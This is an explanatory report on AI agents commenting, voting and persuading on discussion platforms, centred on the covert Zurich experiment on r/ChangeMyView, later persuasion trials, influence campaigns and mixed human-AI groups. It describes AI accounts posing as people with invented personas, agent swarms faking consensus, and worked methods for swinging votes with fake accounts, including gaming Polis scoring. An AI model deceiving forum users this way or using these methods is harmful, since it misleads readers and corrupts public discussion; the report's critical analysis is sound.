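# AI agents as commenters, voters and opinion leaders on online discussion platforms

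## What it means for an AI to take part in a discussion platform

Online discussion platforms are websites and apps where people post opinions, reply to one another and vote on what they read. Some accounts on them now belong to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model (software trained to produce text). These agents act through an account or an interface and have some freedom over what they post or vote for. They comment on Reddit, draft fact-checks on X, rank policy statements on behalf of absent users and talk to one another on a forum of their own. How an agent can affect a discussion depends largely on how the platform treats comments and votes.

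On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where members post an opinion and invite others to change their minds, a user proposed higher pay for teachers of subjects that schools struggle to staff. One commenter answered that paying a physics teacher more than an equally qualified English teacher causes resentment, and that pupils would soon work out which subjects the system values. The poster conceded the point and awarded a delta, the mark a user gives to a comment that changed their view. Another commenter complained of free-market thinking and was told in reply that the military already pays extra for certain skills. A further reply proposing higher pay for all teachers received a second delta.

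The thread is lightly edited from *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the write-up of an experiment in which a University of Zurich team ran undisclosed AI accounts in the community from November 2024 to March 2025. The write-up does not label any comment in the thread as AI-written.

### The places an AI can take

An AI agent could have played almost any role in that exchange. It could have written the reply about the physics teacher, or only voted, moving one reply up the page and another down. The nearest equivalent to voting on X is rating in Community Notes, the platform's system for adding context to posts, where contributors write short notes and rate one another's.

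Votes carry opinions that comments miss. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed members of Reddit communities and found that they were likely to up-vote about half (53.3%) of the viewpoints that clashed with their community, even where they would not post them. An agent that only votes therefore interferes with a signal that quieter members rely on.

The agent could also have stood in for the poster. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent agent that starts from a person's views and takes part when that person cannot. This is a form of delegation, in which a person lets someone else or an AI agent vote or speak for them, usually keeping the right to override the delegate.

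Any of these agents might become an opinion leader, a participant whose stated position moves many others. An agent can do this through persuasion, for example by writing the winning reply in hundreds of threads from the same account. It can also do it through delegation. If 500 people have handed their votes to an agent, it moves 500 votes whenever it changes its position, without having to persuade anyone.

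### Participants and mediators

Agents in all these places are AI participants, because the platform counts their comments, notes or votes as contributions. An AI mediator only summarises, sorts or moderates what people contribute. In Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024), Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University makes the same distinction and adds a third case, deliberation in which AI agents replace people altogether. She means conversations between digital twins, which are AI models that simulate what particular real people would say.

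The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator for small groups. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate group statements, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the most promising. The members then rank and criticise the selected statements, and the system redrafts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report that their 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants often updated their views afterwards and converged on a shared position, so a mediator can change people's views without giving an opinion of its own.

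Polis, open-source software that dates from 2012, does not need to write anything. Participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, set out what happens next. The software keeps a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, and codes the votes as +1, −1 and 0. It compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together, and divides the map into between two and five opinion groups. For each statement it then estimates how likely a member of each group *g* is to agree:

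P(*g*) = (1 + agree votes in *g*) / (2 + all votes in *g*)

Multiplying these probabilities across the groups gives a "group-aware consensus" score, which is high only when every group tends to agree.

Suppose a conversation has split into groups of 80 and 20 people, and everyone votes. Statement X gets 78 agree votes from the large group and 2 from the small one. Statement Y gets 60 and 14. X wins by simple counting, with 80% support against 74%. The group-aware score reverses the order, giving X 0.963 × 0.136 = 0.131 and Y 0.744 × 0.682 = 0.507. Taiwan's vTaiwan process used Polis to deliberate on the regulation of Uber, among other questions.

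Some researchers would limit AI to mediating discussions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI should lower the barriers to discussion without substituting machine judgment for human choice, and contrasts this with proposals that rely on delegated votes. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) requires a human in the loop for most AI interventions in live discussions. Low and colleagues point out that people must still read, write and come back under such limits, so human attention restricts how many can take part.

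They are right about the limit, but Tessler and colleagues found that views converged among people who were present, wrote their own opinions and read the group's statement. A person who leaves this work to a delegate may also lose the chance to reconsider their view.

The line between the two roles is also less clear than the definitions suggest. An AI tool can misrepresent people's perspectives when it summarises them, according to Carnegie Council's article. The Habermas Machine's second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, which is close to voting on their behalf. It is still a mediator because the members then rank the drafts themselves.

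### How a contribution becomes influence

On a busy platform, influence begins with which posts and comments people see first. Reddit's basic score for a post or comment is its up-votes minus its down-votes, and those with higher scores appear higher on the page. Glenski and Weninger (2016) noted in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments of a thread by default, while popular threads drew thousands.

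To measure the effect of a single vote, researchers cast single random votes on live Reddit posts and comments between September 2013 and January 2014. An extra up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, not counting the vote itself. An extra down-vote cut a comment's final score by 37% on average, while an extra up-vote had no clear effect on a comment's average score. A few very high scores dominate averages like these, but the effect on posts remained after the researchers removed the top 1% of scores. The figures are old and Reddit has changed since, but the mechanism is general: early votes change what later voters see.

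One vote can matter this much partly because few readers vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) gives a rough estimate that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote.

Votes also build a user's reputation. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, each up-vote on a question gives its author 10 reputation points. The median user in the sample for *Good Question!* (2026) started with 15, so a single up-vote raised that person's reputation by 67%. Reputation unlocks the right to comment, edit and vote, so early approval gives users a say over other people's contributions. On r/ChangeMyView, a program called DeltaBot counts deltas and keeps a public leaderboard (The Next Web, 2019). Community Notes replaces the simple count with a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards agreement between raters who usually disagree, while delegation schemes let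 one participant cast the votes of many.

The plain tally has a weakness that predates AI. If 40,000 people open a thread, 100 of them vote at the 0.25% rate. Suppose each votes on two competing comments, and an operator then adds 16 accounts.

| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of 100 people | 60 up, 40 down: +20 | 45 up, 55 down: −10 |
| After 16 more accounts vote against A and for B | +4 | +6 |

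Sixteen accounts, equal to 0.04% of the audience, have moved the comment that most voters disliked to the top. The operator needs enough accounts to exceed half the gap between the two scores, however many people are reading.

AI makes believable accounts cheaper to create. An account that votes but never writes is easy to suspect, and a person used to have to spend time building a convincing posting history. A language model can now write one for very little money. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues reviewed the persuasion trials available in 2024 and concluded that the greatest potential impact of language models lay in producing persuasive text cheaply and quickly at a roughly human level. The Zurich team has since reported persuasion well above the human baseline on r/ChangeMyView. Greater persuasiveness makes each account more useful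 to whoever runs it, but the low cost alone was already enough to distort vote counts.

Rules that score statements by agreement across groups resist the simplest version of this attack. In the Polis example, a hundred extra accounts that vote like the large group would raise statement X's score only from 0.131 to 0.134. But twenty accounts could raise it to about 0.53, roughly level with the genuine compromise, if they voted like the small group on other statements, so that the software placed them in that group, and then agreed with X. The protection is weakest when a group is small.

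Digg, a site for sharing and ranking links, closed its relaunched service in March 2026 after bots flooded it, according to Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'*. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) quotes Digg's chief executive as saying that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and that a platform which cannot trust its votes and comments has "lost the foundation a community platform is built on." Digg is not a neutral source on its own closure, but few companies would readily admit that they could not trust their own votes.

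### Disclosed and covert participation

An AI participant is disclosed when other users can see that a machine runs the account, and covert when the account passes for a person. Reddit has long had both. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes Reddit's informal code for developers, under which they should put the word "bot" in the username. Many disclosed bots explain rules or post jokes. Reddit has since made the custom more formal by giving permitted automated accounts an [App] label, which appears on their profiles from 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

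Some accounts are partly human and partly automated. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), a person who pastes AI-written comments into an ordinary account does not break Reddit's site-wide policies, although individual communities can be stricter. The Zurich accounts were a similar case. *Can AI Change Your View?* calls them "semi-automated" because AI models wrote the comments and a researcher reviewed each one for harmful content. They still broke the community's rules, because nobody told its members about the AI. The accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, and the team reports that no user voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments.

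Readers who don't know that a commenter is an AI can't choose to discount its comments or decline to take part for that reason. Disclosure can also affect experimental results, because people may respond to the AI label as well as the argument. Results from covert experiments, in which people believe a person made the argument, therefore can't be assumed to hold for disclosed AI without further testing, or vice versa.

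Covert participation is more extreme when AI agents act as a coordinated group. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of agents that infiltrate communities together and fabricate a consensus. As of October 2026, this was still mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components are already emerging, but finds no proof that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

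### What to measure

Opinion formation covers both what people come to believe and how varied their beliefs remain. A delta shows only that someone publicly acknowledged a change of view, not how large the change was or whether it lasted. Variety has to be measured separately, because a thousand people who each take a sensible point from the same agent may end up better informed but more alike, and the average shift in opinion would not show that their views had converged.

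Human participation means people writing, rating and staying on the platform. The risk is crowding out, in which AI contributions cause people to contribute less. A drop in the human share of contributions can be mistaken for crowding out. If people write 1,000 notes a month and AI agents add another 1,000, the human share drops to half even though people are writing as many notes as before. If the human total falls to 600, people are contributing less, but it still has to be shown that the AI notes caused the fall, since people also leave platforms for other reasons.

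On platforms that attach money to votes and opinions, earnings are the money participants gain or lose through them. Karma and reputation points do not count as earnings. Where the platform divides a fixed sum, whatever an agent wins for its owner leaves less for other participants, so human earnings can shrink even if total payouts stay the same.

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, so that the judge can supervise them. A poster who awards deltas on r/ChangeMyView is a little like such a judge, but the commenters choose their own sides, and most of the questions have no answer that could be used to check the verdict.

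## Covert AI commenters on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

The r/ChangeMyView community had 3.8 million members when the University of Zurich experiment became public in April 2025, according to Ho (2025). Its rules require every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of the poster's view, and users publicly award "deltas" to replies that change their minds. Many earlier studies of AI persuasion had relied on paid participants who knew that researchers were watching them. The Zurich team wanted to study persuasion among people who were arguing for their own reasons.

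### From new post to AI reply

Language models did most of the work in the procedure that *Can AI Change Your View?* describes. It had six steps:

1. A model with web search discarded any new post that needed knowledge of events after December 2023, since the models writing the replies might not know about them.
2. The software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, called generic, personalised and community-aligned. It balanced the conditions by topic and by how easy the posts were to read.
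3. In the personalised condition only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Models drafted 16 candidate replies. Generic and personalised drafts came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Community-aligned drafts came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas in the past.
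5. A language model acting as judge compared the drafts in pairs and knocked out the loser each time, so that one draft remained after four rounds.
6. An account posted the winning draft after a random delay, centred on 15 minutes and never shorter than 10 minutes or longer than three hours.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts in this way. More than half of those posts were later deleted, and the team excluded them from the analysis, leaving 478.

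| Condition | Share of replies that won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among active users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.168 | 0.12–0.23 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Personalised | 0.180 | 0.13–0.25 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Community-aligned | 0.090 | 0.05–0.14 | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 0.027 | 0.02–0.03 | | |

The percentiles compare each AI condition with individual people. "Active users" had posted at least 30 comments in the community in the year before the experiment, and "experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. A person with an 18% success rate would have ranked ahead of all but about one in 170 active users.

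Profiling the posters made almost no difference. Personalised replies won deltas 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones, or roughly one extra delta for every 80 posts, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it gives no good evidence for one. Training a model on comments that had won deltas seems to have made its replies less persuasive. These community-aligned replies won deltas about half as often as the generic ones, though still more often than the human baseline.

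### Why the press figures look lower

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. That is a success rate of 7.7%, about half the average of the three AI conditions in the table. The two rates can both be correct because they use different denominators.

The press figure divides by every comment the accounts wrote. Dividing 1,783 comments by 1,061 posts gives about 1.7 per post, so the accounts apparently wrote follow-up replies in many threads. An exchange in which an account wrote three comments and won one delta counts as one success in three tries when measured by comment, but one in one when measured by post. The press total also includes the deleted posts that the team left out, and it may cover a slightly longer period because the team wrote its abstract while the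 experiment was still running.

The published rates work out to about 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts if the three conditions were about the same size. The other 67 or so presumably came from deleted posts and follow-up replies.

The 7.7% reported in the press can't be fairly compared with the human 2.7%. The human baseline counts only direct replies to a post, and it treats a reply as successful if a delta appears anywhere in the conversation below it. A fair comparison would need a human success rate across all comments, not just direct replies, and nobody has published one.

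### What the comparison with people can bear

Random assignment makes the three AI conditions comparable with one another, but not with human commenters, who chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in.

The deleted posts are a problem for both comparisons. A poster who loses interest may delete the post without awarding a delta, in which case the surviving posts overrepresent people who were engaged and ready to concede. The abstract does not report whether the human baseline also leaves out deleted posts. Even if none of the 583 deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI success rate would be about 70 in 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human baseline. Deletion could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

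A language model also picked each AI reply as the best of 16 in a tournament, while the human baseline includes every reply, however hasty. Suppose half of a model's drafts would win a delta 5% of the time and the other half 15% of the time. Posting a draft at random would succeed 10% of the time, but a judge that could reliably spot the better drafts would raise this to almost 15% without any improvement in the writing. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists this kind of selection among the reasons why AI might out-persuade people, and compares it to having a team of speechwriters and picking the speech most likely to work. Anyone running such accounts would have this advantage, but it means that the experiment measured the whole process of generating and selecting replies, and a single draft from the same models might have done much worse. The percentiles address part of this objection because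 they compare the AI accounts with regular and successful commenters.

Reply speed is a weaker explanation. The accounts usually replied quickly, and early replies get more attention, but the team reports that the results held when it controlled for the time between post and comment.

The hardest problem in interpreting the experiment is that the accounts made things up. Raphael Wimmer found a document with the prompts the team planned to use, and Willison (2025) quotes from it in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The prompt prohibited "deception and lying about facts and real events", but let the model invent a persona and share details of that persona's past. One account invented a Hispanic wife, her parents' emigration from El Salvador and the family's views on immigration control. Willison points out that the experiment may therefore show only that debaters,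 human or machine, do better when they can fabricate a life story than when they must stick to their own. The team had no condition in which the models argued without invented experience, so its data cannot separate the effect of fabrication from the models' skill at arguing.

Deltas do not measure how far a view moved or whether the change lasted, and the team did not follow up with the posters weeks later. Posters on r/ChangeMyView have also volunteered to hear opposing views, so they may be easier to persuade than most people.

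The finding is narrower than the headlines suggested. A system that drafted many replies, chose among them and was free to invent personal experience won deltas far more often than the average commenter, and more often than nearly all the regulars. It is unknown how much of this success came from better arguments.

### The dispute over consent

The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators announced it publicly on 26 April. The CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025) sets out their objections. The researchers had not asked permission, which the moderators would have refused. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers had mined people's posting histories to target them personally, and had switched from the "values based arguments" approved by the university's ethics commission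 to personalised ones without consulting it again. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had recently studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the community's discussions, without exposing any members to covert AI.

In their message to the moderators, the researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI-written comments but defended the decision. They wrote that people on r/ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their views, that announcing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the research question was important enough to justify breaking the rules. According to NBC Miami, they later answered members' questions on Reddit and said that their prompts told the models to avoid "deception and lying about true events" and that a review of the comments the moderators had flagged found nothing harmful or deceptive.

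That defence does not fit well with what the accounts posted. One account's false claim to be a rape survivor deceived readers even if it misstated no public fact. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the researchers also maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. But The Decoder found an account that had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The Decoder also quotes a line from the system prompt, the models' standing instructions, in which the researchers told the models that the users had given informed consent, which none had, and that the models need not worry about ethics or privacy.

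The university first stood by the project, but its position shifted over the following days. The ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but it judged the risks to be minimal and thought that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. It also had no legal power to stop publication. A university spokesperson later said that the committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally" challenging and had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. Such advice is not binding, according to the spokesperson's statement in the AI Incident Database. The committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before they start.

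Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, as reported in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The company banned all the accounts. It had already removed 21 of the 34 that the researchers disclosed, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, and the moderators' post lists the other 13 as still active. Reddit's own enforcement had caught those 21 for one reason or another, although no member voiced a suspicion that the comments came from an AI.

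Researchers elsewhere were mostly concerned about the experiment's effect on the community. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes both. The university's risk assessment was about trauma to individuals, which makes it difficult to use as an answer to Gilbert's concern. Even members who never encountered one of the 34 accounts now have a reason to doubt moving personal stories from strangers.

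The researchers decided not to publish, the university told Retraction Watch. They also issued a fuller apology and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. This met the moderators' main demand, but anyone who cites the experiment is relying on results that never went through peer review. Outside researchers also cannot use the data to find out what happened on the deleted posts or how often the successful replies relied on an invented personal history.

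The researchers were right that announcing the AI would have made it a different experiment. But it is possible to tell people they are in a study without telling them which of their conversation partners is a machine, and later trials have done so.

### Persuasion trials with consenting participants

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Participants agreed to take part but did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, a web application randomly matched each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. Each persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. Participants rated their attitude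 from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

This design fixes several weaknesses of the Reddit experiment. Participants were randomly assigned to talk to an AI or a person, the researchers measured how much their attitudes shifted, and the human persuaders were about as strong a group as the researchers could assemble. They included the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Cash prizes of up to £1,000 gave them an incentive to persuade.

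The AI systems were still more persuasive. Averaged over the first two experiments, they shifted attitudes by 13.9 points more than the control conversation did and 6.0 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. Coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

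| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |

The bottom two rows are the most informative part of the study. When the researchers made the AI write short messages and wait before sending them, it did no better than a coached debater, and its number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. A correlation between group averages cannot prove that the claims caused the persuasion, and the restriction changed both message length and speed. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues make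 a good case that much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could supply.

Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's information was wrong. On a forum, unlike in a private chat, other members can correct a false claim, but they have to notice it and the correction needs enough votes to be seen.

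It is uncertain how much of the Reddit result this explains. A debater in a live chat has about a minute and a half to type an answer, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, which they acknowledge may have slowed people down. Someone replying on Reddit can spend an hour on a long comment and fill it with links. The AI's advantage in volume should therefore be smaller within a single Reddit thread, so the tournament and the invented life stories are more likely explanations. The AI does have an advantage in volume across threads, because no person can write careful replies to a thousand posts.

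The AI's advantage over canvassers was also much smaller than the sixfold advantage that the Zurich team reported over ordinary commenters. Canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points against the control, and the AI moved them by another 5.9, making it a little under twice as effective. The comparison is rough, because the Zurich team counted deltas rather than points on an attitude scale.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. A pound is a small sum, and people may be harder to persuade when their savings or their vote is at stake.

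Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to a level that the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. There was no lasting difference in donations. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but it covers a longer period than earlier studies of conversational AI, which stopped at one or two months. One of those, a well-known paper on using chatbots to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, now carries a warning from *Science* about inconsistencies between the manuscript and the published analysis. Corrected results from that paper's team closely match the originals, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags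 paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, and the journal is still evaluating them.

If the changes of mind that earned the Zurich accounts their deltas fade at a similar rate, most would be gone within a year. A single conversation with an AI shifts people's views substantially at first but only slightly in the long term. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, which matters because people who use a forum every day may meet the same accounts repeatedly.

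Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research has not found that AI labels make messages less persuasive. Disclosure still matters for consent, but it would be unwise to rely on it to keep AI comments from swaying readers.

### Influence campaigns run by AI agents

The Zurich team warned that others could use the same capability to manipulate opinion. On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and two private companies in Israel had recently conducted campaigns in which AI agents operated networks of fake accounts with little human involvement. The campaigns ran on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, according to The Indian Express' version of the story, *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*. US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Iranian and Chinese operations to state-backed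 groups.

The accounts in the Iranian campaign posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them during the first half of 2026. US officials and researchers called the campaigns relatively crude, but also among the first known in which agents built on Chinese models handled almost every stage of the work, according to Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026).

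One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, used agents to run about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of the country's elections. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the *NYT* that this was defensive research into how people could misuse AI models and that the accounts had not been very successful at boosting engagement, according to The Jerusalem Post. He has an interest in playing down the effect, but no independent measurement contradicts him.

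These are the closest documented cases so far to the coordinated AI groups that Schroeder and colleagues warned about. They show that states and companies can now run large numbers of fake people cheaply, but not that anyone changed their mind. A follower count measures reach at best. Most followers will have scrolled past a meme in a second or two, whereas participants in the persuasion trials spent a quarter of an hour in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves expect mass persuasion to depend more on how many people see a message than on how persuasive it is.

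The campaigns are therefore worrying for a different reason than the Zurich experiment. The Zurich accounts worked one thread at a time and relied on the quality of each reply. An operator with a thousand accounts can succeed with mediocre posts, and can have several accounts agree with one another in front of the same reader, which adds group pressure to the argument's own effect.

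## Experiments with mixed groups of people and AI agents

Researchers cannot easily tell on a live forum whether several agreeing accounts put extra pressure on a reader, because outsiders rarely know which accounts are AI agents, and people who dislike a discussion may leave without saying why. In a controlled group, researchers set the number of agents, write their instructions and decide what the human members know about them. They can change one of these at a time and run the same discussion without agents for comparison.

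The groups in these experiments are small, the sessions are short, and participants have little at stake. But the persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues paired one person with one persuader, so they cannot show how agents affect a group.

### When agents make up more of the group

Earlier experiments showed that groups of people, and later groups made up only of language models, can settle on shared conventions without a leader. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined people and AI agents in the same groups and varied the share of agents.

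Each session had 24 players and 40 rounds. In every round the software paired the players at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Each player described it in one English sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. One player might write that the figure looks like a sitting rabbit, and another that it is an asymmetrical arrangement of triangles and a square. Neither would be wrong, but closer matches paid more, so each player had a reason to write more like the other. The human players, recruited from universities in China, knew that any partner might be an AI but not how many agents were playing. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

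To measure agreement, the researchers turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. They then adjusted for players' personal styles and averaged the similarity of the final descriptions over all pairs of players, on a scale where identical descriptions would score 1.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Agreement in the final round |
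|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 |

Groups with a few agents showed slightly stronger agreement, those in which agents made up a third or a half showed much weaker agreement, and those with a large majority of agents again showed strong agreement. To see whether the people or the agents had changed more, Chen and colleagues measured how far each side moved towards the other's opening descriptions. With three agents in the group, the agents seem to have moved further than the people, although three are too few for a reliable comparison. In all the groups with more agents, the people moved further.

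The groups with 3 and 18 agents therefore reached similar levels of agreement, but on different vocabulary. The shared vocabulary of the group with 3 agents included "rabbit" and "sit", while words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical" dominated that of the group with 18. A language model rated how much each description likened the figure to something in the real world, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 with 3 agents and 0.05 with 18.

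There were only enough human players for one group per condition, so the data don't show how much two all-human groups would have differed. Players in the same group copy one another, so a phrase that happens to catch on early can decide the outcome for all 24. The dip in the middle may be real, but confirming it would require repeating the experiment with many groups at each mix of people and AI agents.

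The paper also makes the agents' influence on vocabulary sound larger than it was. For each word that lasted to the end, the researchers counted early uses by agents (*a*) and by people (*h*), and divided each count by that side's share of the group (*p*):

score = (*a* / *p*ₐ) / (*a* / *p*ₐ + *h* / *p*ₕ)

A score of 0.5 means that the average agent and the average person used the word equally often. In the group where a third of the members were agents, the average score was 0.607. Chen and colleagues describe this as agents contributing 60.7% of the final words, but the formula has already corrected for group size. For a single word, a score of 0.607 would mean that the average agent used it about one and a half times as often as the average person. Agents would then account for roughly 44% of its early uses, which is still more than their one-third share of the group.

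The researchers scored clusters of meaning in the same way. The agents' score for meaning in that group works out at about 0.36, so people still had more influence over what the descriptions were about. In the group with 18 agents, the score was 1, so every lasting idea had spread through agents first.

### Why the agents had influence

Because the agents were copies of one model, their descriptions were much more alike than the people's before any interaction, and changed less from round to round. People who adapted to whichever partner they met kept seeing similar sentences.

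Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the agents' instructions while keeping their share at a third. Telling the agents to imitate their partners did not significantly change agreement, but it reduced the agents' influence on meaning relative to their influence on wording. Telling the agents to keep their own wording lowered agreement by a further 9.6% and more than doubled their relative influence on meaning.

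Replacing the model with a smaller one from the same family, which was less consistent from round to round, raised agreement from 0.534 to 0.725, slightly above the all-human group. The share at which agents start to disrupt a group therefore depends on the model, so a platform could not use one third as a general warning level.

People said they were less willing to adopt descriptions they thought came from an AI. After the game, each person reviewed nine of their own rounds, guessed whether the partner had been a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to use the partner's description. They rated descriptions they attributed to an AI 0.46 points lower, after the researchers controlled for length, similarity to the person's own description and closeness to the group's average. People were more willing to use descriptions closer to the group's average.

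The penalty disappeared in the group with 18 agents, where people were more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to AI. They also agreed less with the group's final description than people in groups with few agents. Chen and colleagues infer that pressure to conform had worn down people's resistance. That is plausible, but the group included only six people.

Another possible explanation for the penalty is that dislike led to the AI label. People were guessing who was an AI from the descriptions, so someone who disliked a cold, geometric sentence may have attributed it to a machine. The ratings also record what participants said after the game, and people may have behaved differently while playing.

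### Conformity to a group of agents

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) put each person alone in a group chat with three agents. The experiment shows how people respond to a united group of agents, but not how they respond when other people in the chat support them.

The question goes back to Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group agree on a wrong answer. They followed the group in about a third of these trials. More recently, Song and colleagues found that several AI agents with the same opinion also put pressure on people, and the effect was strongest with three agents. Lee and Lee asked whether a lone dissenter or a gradually growing opposition would work differently.

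The 127 participants, from the UK and the US, each discussed one matter of preference, such as whether customers must always leave a tip, and one factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. They rated their opinion from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of four rounds of messages. For some participants, all three GPT-4o agents argued against their starting view. For others, one agent opposed them and two supported them throughout. In the remaining chats, one agent opposed the participant at first, then won over one of the other two agents in the third round and the other in the fourth.

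The figures in points below follow from the coefficients of the statistical models that Lee and Lee report, averaged over the four rounds.

| | All three oppose | One opposes | Opposition spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of opinion change, factual claim | 31 points | 24 points | 18 points |
| Net change towards the opposing view, factual claim | 12 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| Changed sides at least once, factual claim | 46% | 26% | 37% |
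| Size of opinion change, preference | 11 points | 11 points | 11 points |

People's views on factual claims moved most when they faced three opposing agents, but much of that movement was not towards the agents' view. About a quarter of these people moved consistently towards the agents' view, 17% became consistently more sure of their own, and the rest moved in both directions. The net change was about the same with one opponent as with three. The differences between conditions in net change and in how many people changed sides were not statistically reliable.

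"Conformity" is therefore too strong a word for the result. A united group of agents made people waver on factual questions but did not reliably persuade them, and on questions of preference the number of agents who disagreed made no difference. Some of the wavering may have had nothing to do with the agents. Every condition included opposition, and people who are unsure whether koalas are bears may change their answer just because they are asked five times.

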